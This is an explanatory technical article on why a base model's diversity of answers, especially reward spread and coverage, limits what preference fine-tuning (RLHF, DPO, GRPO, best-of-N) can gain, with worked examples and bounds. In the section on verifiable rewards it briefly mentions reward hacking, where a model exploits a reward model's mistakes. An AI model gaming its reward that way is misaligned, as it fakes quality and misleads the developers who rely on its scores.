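# How output diversity of a base model limits gains from preference fine-tuning

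## The training steps involved and the argument to be tested

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. People, or another model in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the training then makes answers like it more likely. Developers use this stage to make a model more helpful, safer or more pleasant to read. They usually report the gain as the model's score on a test after this stage minus its score before. The size of the gain depends on the training method, but it also depends on the answers the model could already give, because choosing between two equally good answers achieves little.

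### From predicting text to answering

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large collection of text so that it gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and pretraining maximizes the average logarithm of that product, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered*.

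The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009.

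To generate an answer, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. The answers a model gives to one prompt over many runs are its candidates for that prompt.

As a simple example, suppose a model has only four possible answers to a prompt, and each answer has a reward, a number that measures how good it is.

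| Reward of the answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model gives it | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The mean reward is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 + 0.01 × 6 = 1.73. Someone who asks once will most likely get a poor answer, even though the model writes a far better one about once in a hundred tries. A real model has an enormous number of possible answers, but each still has a probability and a reward, so the mean reward is defined in the same way.

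Supervised fine-tuning usually comes between pretraining and preference fine-tuning. Developers show the base model example prompts with good answers and train it to predict those answers token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe and about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. The model learns to respond to a question instead of extending it, but the range of its answers tends to narrow. Preference fine-tuning begins with the starting model, which papers call the reference policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions). Some experiments skip the supervised stage and use the base model itself as the starting model.

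### Learning from comparisons

In the standard procedure, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt and a person marks the one they prefer. The comparisons therefore cover only answers that the starting model gives with some regularity. But developers often reuse public collections of preference pairs, which may contain other models' answers.

To turn such judgements into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and says that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

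$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change it. In the example above, a judge would prefer the answer with reward 3 to the one with reward 2 about 73% of the time, and the answer with reward 6 to the one with reward 1 more than 99% of the time. When two answers have the same reward, the judge is equally likely to choose either, so the label carries no information about quality.

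A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on the pairs by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The trained model can score any number of new answers without further human work.

Reinforcement learning then uses those scores. The model being tuned writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that answers with high scores become more likely. This whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its usual objective:

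$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over the training prompts. Here $\pi$ is the tuned model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term, the KL divergence, measures in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) how far the tuned model's distribution over answers has moved, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If training raised the probability of the best answer in the example from 0.01 to 0.10, every appearance of that answer would cost $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained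 on, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective also has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's own probabilities according to reward.

Two algorithms are common for this step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict how much reward a partial answer will lead to, raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted, and limits how far one update can shift token probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this formula.

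Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the preference pairs directly, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the starting model.

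Best-of-N sampling does not train the language model. It draws N answers from the model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This uses N times as much computation per prompt, but it is a useful point of comparison because any improvement comes only from selecting among answers the model already gives.

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. In verifiable-reward training, developers use such a program in place of the reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. In another, the model writes a function for Fibonacci numbers and gets the reward if the code passes a set of unit tests, which check that it returns the known result for each of several inputs.

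### The argument

The claim that output diversity limits the gain rests on four premises:

1. Preference fine-tuning mostly shifts probability among answers that the starting model already gives.
2. The improvement this brings grows with how much those answers differ in quality.
3. The training signal also comes from those differences.
4. Model size and the breadth of the pretraining text change them.

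If all four hold, a measured gain depends on the starting model as well as the method, so a method that looks weak on one model might look strong on another.

Premise 1 is close to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory of post-training, the view that the stages after pretraining amplify valuable behaviour already present in the base model. He expects the theory to remain correct only for lighter training, because the later stages have grown so much. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. The premise therefore needs the qualifier "mostly", and how much it must be qualified probably depends on how long and how hard the training is.

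The running example shows the idea behind premise 2. Moving probability from the answer with reward 1 to the answer with reward 6 raises the mean reward. If all four answers had a reward of 1.73, the mean would start at the same value, but moving probability among them could not change it.

Premise 3 is about learning, which is separate from how much there is to gain. An algorithm uses differences in reward between answers to determine how to update the model. In GRPO, for example, when every answer in a group has the same reward, each reward minus the mean is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the variance of the reward over a model's own answers to a prompt is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The same reward model can give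 a high variance with one language model and a low variance with another.

Under premise 4, the differences between a base model's answers depend on how developers build it, but the effect could go in either direction. A bigger model with broader pretraining might widen the differences by writing excellent answers that a small one never would, or shrink them by answering nearly every prompt well.

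The method is still important. Lambert mentions OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with mostly the same pretraining.

One experiment shows why the conclusion matters and how hard it is to establish. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, proposed a better kind of reward model and tested it by running the same DPO recipe on two starting models of similar size, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B. For each of 20,000 prompts, the starting model wrote eight candidate answers, and the reward model picked a preference pair from them. The researchers evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a fixed rival and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. With the new reward model, Tulu3-8B-SFT's win rate rose from 12.8% to 25.0%,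 more than three times the percentage-point gain of Qwen3-8B, which rose from 37.4% to 40.9%.

Kawabata and Sugawara use a version of the argument above to explain a narrower finding. Replacing an ordinary reward model with theirs added 6.0 points for Tulu3-8B-SFT but only 2.7 for Qwen3-8B. Their explanation is that Qwen3-8B had already gone through several stages of training for reasoning, which tend to make a model's outputs less diverse, and a better reward model helps less when the candidates it chooses from are less varied. They did not test this explanation, and the two models began at very different scores, so Qwen3-8B may simply have had fewer easy improvements left.

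### Why evidence from mathematics and code is relevant

Much of the recent research that bears on these premises uses verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. A checking program returns the same score every time, uses almost no computation, and doesn't require running a second model, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, adds that verifiable rewards avoid the subjectivity of human preferences and the expense of collecting them. They were also meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes instead of writing better answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives this as the purpose of the switch, and notes that the approach suits only tasks that are easy to check. Training for open-ended helpfulness mostly still needs a learned reward model.

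Problems with checkable answers also make it easier to study a model's candidate answers, because a researcher can sample hundreds per problem and count the correct ones. The usual statistic is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Measuring helpfulness this way would require judging every answer, and errors in judgement would be mixed with real differences in quality.

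The argument covers both kinds of training because they share their structure. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave verifiable-reward training its current name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. PPO and GRPO work with either source of reward, and the four premises don't depend on where the reward comes from. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the mean reward is the share of correct answers, and the candidates for a problem differ in quality exactly when some are right and some are wrong. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites studies of both kinds of training in which the main score rose while the answers became less varied.

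Still, results from training with a checker do not automatically transfer to preference fine-tuning. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and training may repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Such a run can move much further from its starting model than a typical preference run. A limit found there is therefore likely to hold for preference fine-tuning too, but finding no limit would be weaker evidence that preference fine-tuning has none. A reward of 0 or 1 also does not distinguish between correct answers, so a clear proof and a muddled one both score 1, though people's preferences often depend on such differences.

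## Kinds of output diversity, and which kind matters

The argument depends on how much a model's candidates differ in quality. Papers on language models also use "diversity" for differences in wording, meaning or probability, and a model can have plenty of one kind and none of another. Several of the measures are easy to compute for a model that answers the question "What is 12 × 3?" eight times, with final answers of 36, 36, 36, 36, 36, 38, 38 and 63.

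### Wording and meaning

Lexical diversity is variety in the words themselves. The usual measure, distinct-n, pools the candidates for one prompt and looks at their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

If three candidates read "the answer is 36", "the answer is 36" and "twelve threes make 36", they contain six runs of three words, but only four different ones, so distinct-3 is 4/6, or 0.67. Longer answers tend to score lower because common phrases have more chances to recur. Some researchers correct for this by cutting all answers to the same length. Others divide by the number of different n-grams that random draws would give, as do Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

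Semantic diversity is variety in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of candidates, where the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

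The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), expresses semantic diversity as an effective number of different answers. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the computation. It starts from the table of similarities between all n candidates, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of the resulting matrix. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

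$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all n candidates are identical and n when they have nothing in common. Four candidates that consist of two unrelated answers, each given twice, have eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 and a score of 2. If the model gives one of those answers three times and the other once, the score falls to 1.75.

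Diversity in wording and diversity in meaning can change in opposite directions. In the open model family Olmo 3, for example, Karouzos and colleagues found that fine-tuning made outputs more similar in meaning, while variety in wording stayed stable or increased.

### Entropy and the number of different answers

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Token entropy applies this to the choice of the next token. *QUATRO* (2026) gives the standard formula for position $t$ in an answer,

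$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Researchers then average over positions. A model that hesitates between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. One that gives 97% to a single token and 1% to each of three others has 0.17.

Token entropy takes little extra computation because the model already produces the token probabilities, but it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that semantic diversity rose with entropy in both, but nearly three times as steeply after fine-tuning. A base model and its fine-tuned version can therefore have the same entropy but differ in semantic diversity.

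For questions with a short final answer, a researcher can count the distinct answers and ignore the reasoning. The eight candidates for 12 × 3 contain three distinct answers, with shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, which gives an answer entropy of 0.90 nats. But an arithmetic question has only one right answer, so a higher count mostly means more kinds of mistake.

### pass@k and reward spread

None of the measures so far takes quality into account. pass@k does, if a program can check the answers. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

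$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, an unbiased estimate of pass@k. They then average the estimates over problems. With five correct answers out of eight, the estimate is 0.63 for pass@1 and 1 − 3/28, or 0.89, for pass@2.

Since the formula contains only p, two models that are right equally often have the same pass@k, even if one always repeats a single solution and the other finds ten. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) criticize pass@k for this in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@20 of 99.7%, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, warn against using pass@k on multiple-choice questions for this reason.

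The reward spread is the standard deviation of the reward over a starting model's candidates for one prompt:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big]}, \qquad \bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)].$$

In the earlier example, where the model has four possible answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the reward spread is 0.88. When a checker gives only 0 or 1, the spread equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are right. This spread is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are right, and zero when all or none are. For the eight candidates above, it is 0.48.

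The spread in rewards has to be measured one prompt at a time, because pooling easy and hard prompts would mix differences between questions with differences between answers. It also depends on the reward model's scale: doubling every reward doubles the spread, so spreads under two reward models are comparable only after rescaling. A learned reward model's mistakes add to the spread too, so some of it may not reflect quality.

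### Hard cases

These measures can diverge widely in extreme cases, such as a model that phrases a single answer in a hundred ways, one that outputs random strings, and one that is always right.

| | One answer, many phrasings | Random strings | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | high | near its maximum | high or low |
| Semantic diversity | close to none | can be high | high or low |
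| Token entropy | high | near its maximum | high or low |
| Distinct final answers | one | many, all unreadable | one, if only one is correct |
| pass@k | 0 or 1 for every k | 0 | 1 |
| Reward spread | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases, fine-tuning gains nothing by shifting probability among the candidates, and only the reward spread is zero in all of them. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that measures based on entropy or vocabulary, including the Vendi score, can rate random text as highly diverse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) warns that irrelevant noise can similarly inflate a model's entropy during training without any new reasoning.

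The model with many phrasings has zero reward spread only if the reward ignores wording. If people prefer some phrasings to others, the spread is above zero and variety in wording is useful.

Random strings no longer count as diverse if diversity is measured only among acceptable answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines validity as the total probability of the set V of valid answers, and diversity as $e^{H}/|V|$, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution within V. If ten answers are valid and the model splits its valid output evenly between two of them, its diversity is 0.2. The definition assumes that all valid answers are equally good, which suits a request such as "name a random city". Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers this request with "Valparaíso, Chile". But preference fine-tuning cannot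 raise the reward by choosing among equally good answers.

Models with the same entropy can also differ greatly in how much they could gain. For example, two models that each have four equally likely answers both have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the first model's answers have rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the second's have rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6, both models have a mean reward of 3, but their reward spreads are 0 and 2.24. Putting all the probability on the best answer would double the second model's mean reward and leave the first's unchanged.

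The reward spread also doesn't show how the differences in reward are distributed. Suppose a steady model gives answers with rewards of 2 and 4, each half the time, while an erratic model gives an answer with reward 2.9 99% of the time and one with reward 12.95 the other 1%. Both have a mean of 3 and a spread of 1. Drawing two answers and keeping the better one raises the steady model's mean to 3.5 and the erratic model's only to 3.1. With 100 draws, the steady model reaches 4.0, its maximum, and the erratic one reaches 9.3. Rare excellent answers therefore become more useful than ordinary differences as the number of draws grows.

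Bad answers can also widen the spread. If a model that was always right starts producing nonsense a tenth of the time, its spread rises from 0 to 0.3. Fine-tuning could then raise accuracy by ten percentage points, but this would only return it to its original level.

The gain depends directly on the reward spread and on coverage, the probability the starting model gives to its best answers. On checkable tasks, the rise from pass@1 to pass@k at a large k indicates how much perfect selection among k answers could add. Entropy, lexical diversity, semantic diversity and the number of distinct answers matter only insofar as they correlate with differences in quality.

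### Why a higher temperature may not add better answers

If variety were all that mattered, it would be easy to obtain. Sampling software has a temperature setting T, which replaces each next-token probability p(v) by

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, which raises the share of every unlikely token, whether it is an unusual but good choice or nonsense. For example, suppose one common token has a probability of 0.95, four rarer valid tokens have 0.01 each, and a thousand invalid tokens have 0.00001 each.

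| Temperature | Common token | Rarer valid tokens | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 11% | 29% |
| 2 | 21% | 9% | 70% |

The rarer valid tokens gain probability at first, then lose it as more probability shifts to the long tail. Because an answer consists of many tokens, the risk of an error accumulates with each token sampled.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. To label a possible next token as valid or invalid, they appended it to the text, let the model complete the answer with its most likely tokens, and had a judge model rate the result. Valid tokens turned up far down the model's ranking, mixed with invalid ones. The researchers conclude from 14 language models that much of the probability a higher temperature takes from the top tokens goes to invalid tokens instead of rare valid ones. Truncating the ranking doesn't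 solve the problem, since any cutoff either drops valid tokens or admits invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

Other studies support this. In a simplified theoretical model, Verine and colleagues show that coverage of the desired texts typically rises with temperature up to a point, then falls below its starting level. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of accuracy in mathematics to wrong continuations at a few sensitive positions. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model matched the entropy of its training data at a temperature of about 1.9, but at that temperature its text was less plausible than the training data.

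Raising the temperature can make answers less varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example in which flattening each token's distribution lowers the entropy of the whole output. For a similar case, suppose a model begins with token A 90% of the time and token B otherwise. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has just one. The entropy over whole answers is 2.40 nats. At a very high temperature, the model begins with B half the time, and the entropy drops to 1.84 nats.

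Raising the temperature can still sometimes uncover extra correct solutions without further training. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) sampled programs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HumanEval+, a set of coding problems. Its pass@100 rose from 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8 to 91.0% at 2.6, then fell steeply near 3.0. But the correct programs at 2.6 were still less varied in structure than those from a version that Fithian and colleagues had trained to produce different solutions.

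### Experiments on entropy and pass@k

Rath and colleagues tested how well pass@k reflects changes in the other measures. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, keeping only those the starting model got right in one to seven of eight attempts. Some runs used GRPO, and others used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples eight answers, keeps the shortest correct one and trains the model to predict it. They ran each method with three random seeds, then drew 32 answers to each of 100 new problems.

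| | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy (nats) | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Change in answer entropy (nats) | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

In every seed, all three diversity measures fell under GRPO and rose under rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The two methods showed no clear difference in pass@8 or pass@32, though the study could have missed a gap of two or three percentage points. GRPO raised pass@1 by about five points over the starting model, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning lowered it by one or two.

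Much of the difference in diversity came from accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer distinct wrong answers. When Rath and colleagues looked only at correct solutions, GRPO's were still about 15% less varied in wording, with a distinct-3 of 0.44 against 0.51. That comparison uses only two seeds because a logging fault overwrote the third seed's data.

This small workshop study started every run from the same model, so it can't show how a starting model's diversity affects the gain. The direction of the changes may also not generalize. Rath and colleagues cite other work in which GRPO raised token entropy in two larger models. The experiment does show that a stable pass@k is poor evidence that a model's range of answers has stayed the same.

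He and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B with its supervised fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, as starting models. During training, each model sampled several answers to a problem and was rewarded for those that matched the most common final answer, whether or not it was correct. Both base models started with higher token entropy, and both did worse. For the Qwen base model, the rate at which this reward agreed with the true answer fell to nearly zero by step 200, while it stayed above 80% for the DeepSeek model. The Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while its supervised version improved for a while and collapsed later.

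Higher entropy did not make these models easier to improve. But rewarding the most common answer helps only if that answer tends to be right, and a model that spreads its probability widely starts with a weaker majority. The same variety could be much more useful with a reward that comes from outside the model. The Qwen comparison is also limited, because the two models may not share a base, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B became unanimous about as early as the base model did.

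Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, modified the pretraining loss so that some models had lower token entropy than others but predicted text about equally well. After verifiable-reward training in mathematics, the low-entropy models scored higher than the high-entropy ones, both at 4 billion parameters and in a 10-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token. However, the low-entropy models had already done better on knowledge and reasoning tests before that training, so their higher final scores don't necessarily mean they gained more from it.

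Measures that include quality don't predict gains perfectly either. He and colleagues measured how much seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families improved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training that rewarded correct answers. The difference between pass@256 and pass@1 predicted these gains less reliably than the number of steps a model lasted under the majority-vote reward. One likely reason is that a very large k gives weight to solutions that are rarely sampled during training. If a model solves a problem once in 256 tries on average, its pass@256 is 63%, but a group of eight sampled answers contains a correct one only 3% of the time.

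## How far choosing among the candidates can raise quality

Both the KL-penalized objective and best-of-N have exact solutions, so anyone who knows the probabilities and rewards of a model's answers can calculate the most that either method could gain. The calculations assume that the reward measures quality correctly and that training finds the optimum. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, so the results are best read as upper limits.

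### Reweighting the starting model's answers

For a single prompt, the objective is the mean reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The probability of each possible answer is a variable, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does with a Lagrange multiplier, gives

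$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + c,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

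A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) confirms that no other distribution does as well. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, where the objective equals $\beta \log Z$. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) note in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that DPO has the same target if people's judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model.

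In the running example, with $\beta = 1$, the calculation looks like this:

| Reward of the answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| Multiplier $e^{r}$ | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 403.4 |
| Starting probability × multiplier | 1.36 | 2.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| New probability | 0.119 | 0.194 | 0.334 | 0.353 |

Dividing each product by their total, 11.43, gives the last row. The mean reward rises by 1.90, from 1.73 to 3.63. Most of the new mean comes from the best answer, which the starting model gave only once in a hundred tries.

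Now suppose the starting model gives that answer once in 10,000 tries, and the probability removed from it goes to the answer with reward 3. The starting mean barely changes, from 1.73 to 1.70, and the reward spread falls only from 0.88 to 0.78. With $\beta = 1$, however, the gain drops from 1.90 to 0.67. Comparing the average quality of the two starting models' answers would not reveal this difference in gain.

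A smaller $\beta$ makes movement cheaper and closes the gap:

| $\beta$ | Gain, best answer at 1% | KL (nats) | Gain, best answer at 0.01% | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 4.09 | 4.18 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 4.27 | 4.60 | 4.26 | 9.05 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, both models give the best answer nearly all the time, but the second has to move about twice as far from its original distribution to do so.

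In practice, $\beta$ is usually even smaller. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the common range as 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 80% of people prefer the first. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, so the tuned model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

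The starting probabilities still matter with such a small $\beta$, although the exact solution seems to make them nearly irrelevant. In the running example, a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the answer with reward 6 over the one with reward 3 by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, enough to overwhelm a starting probability of 0.01% as easily as one of 1%. But a real training run samples a limited number of answers over a limited number of steps, so it may stop well short of this solution. The reward model may also be wrong about rare answers.

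### The gain as a function of reward spread

The formula becomes especially simple if the rewards of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and spread $s$. The logarithm of that distribution is $-(r-m)^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant, and reweighting adds $r/\beta$. Completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{r}{\beta} = -\frac{\big(r - m - s^2/\beta\big)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

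The new rewards are again normal with spread $s$, but their mean is higher by $s^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$. This is also the divergence between the two models' answers, since reweighting leaves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards unchanged. Therefore

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

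If two starting models have reward spreads of 0.5 and 1.0 and a developer uses the same $\beta$ for both, the second gains four times as much reward, partly because it moves further from its starting point. If the developer instead stops both at the same KL divergence from their starting points, the second gains twice as much. Moving further brings diminishing returns, because doubling a model's gain takes four times the KL divergence.

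Real rewards are not exactly normal. More generally, the derivative of the mean reward of $\pi^*$ with respect to $1/\beta$ is the variance of the reward under $\pi^*$. For a normal distribution this variance stays at $s^2$, so the gain is exactly $s^2/\beta$. For a distribution with a finite range, the gain is about $s^2/\beta$ when the penalty is strong, then depends on how the variance changes as probability moves. In the running example, the variance grows from 0.78 to 3.45 as the rare best answer becomes common, so the gain at $\beta = 1$ is 1.90, well above the 0.78 from the normal formula. If the best answer starts at 0.01%, it remains rare, and the formula gives 0.61, close to the true 0.67.

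A better training algorithm can't escape the square-root relationship if the rewards have thin tails. Mroueh (2024) shows this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The proof can start from the maximum value found above, $\beta \log Z$. Writing $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, no model $\pi$ can exceed that value, so for every $\lambda > 0$

$$\lambda \cdot \text{gain} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda (r(x,y) - \bar r(x))}.$$

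Rewards are sub-Gaussian if the last term is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for some number $\sigma$, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$ then gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The bound applies to any method, including DPO and best-of-N, and $\sigma$ depends only on how rewards are distributed over the starting model's answers. Mroueh concludes that only fatter tails in that distribution could allow reward to rise faster. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also gives a square-root limit for best-of-N.

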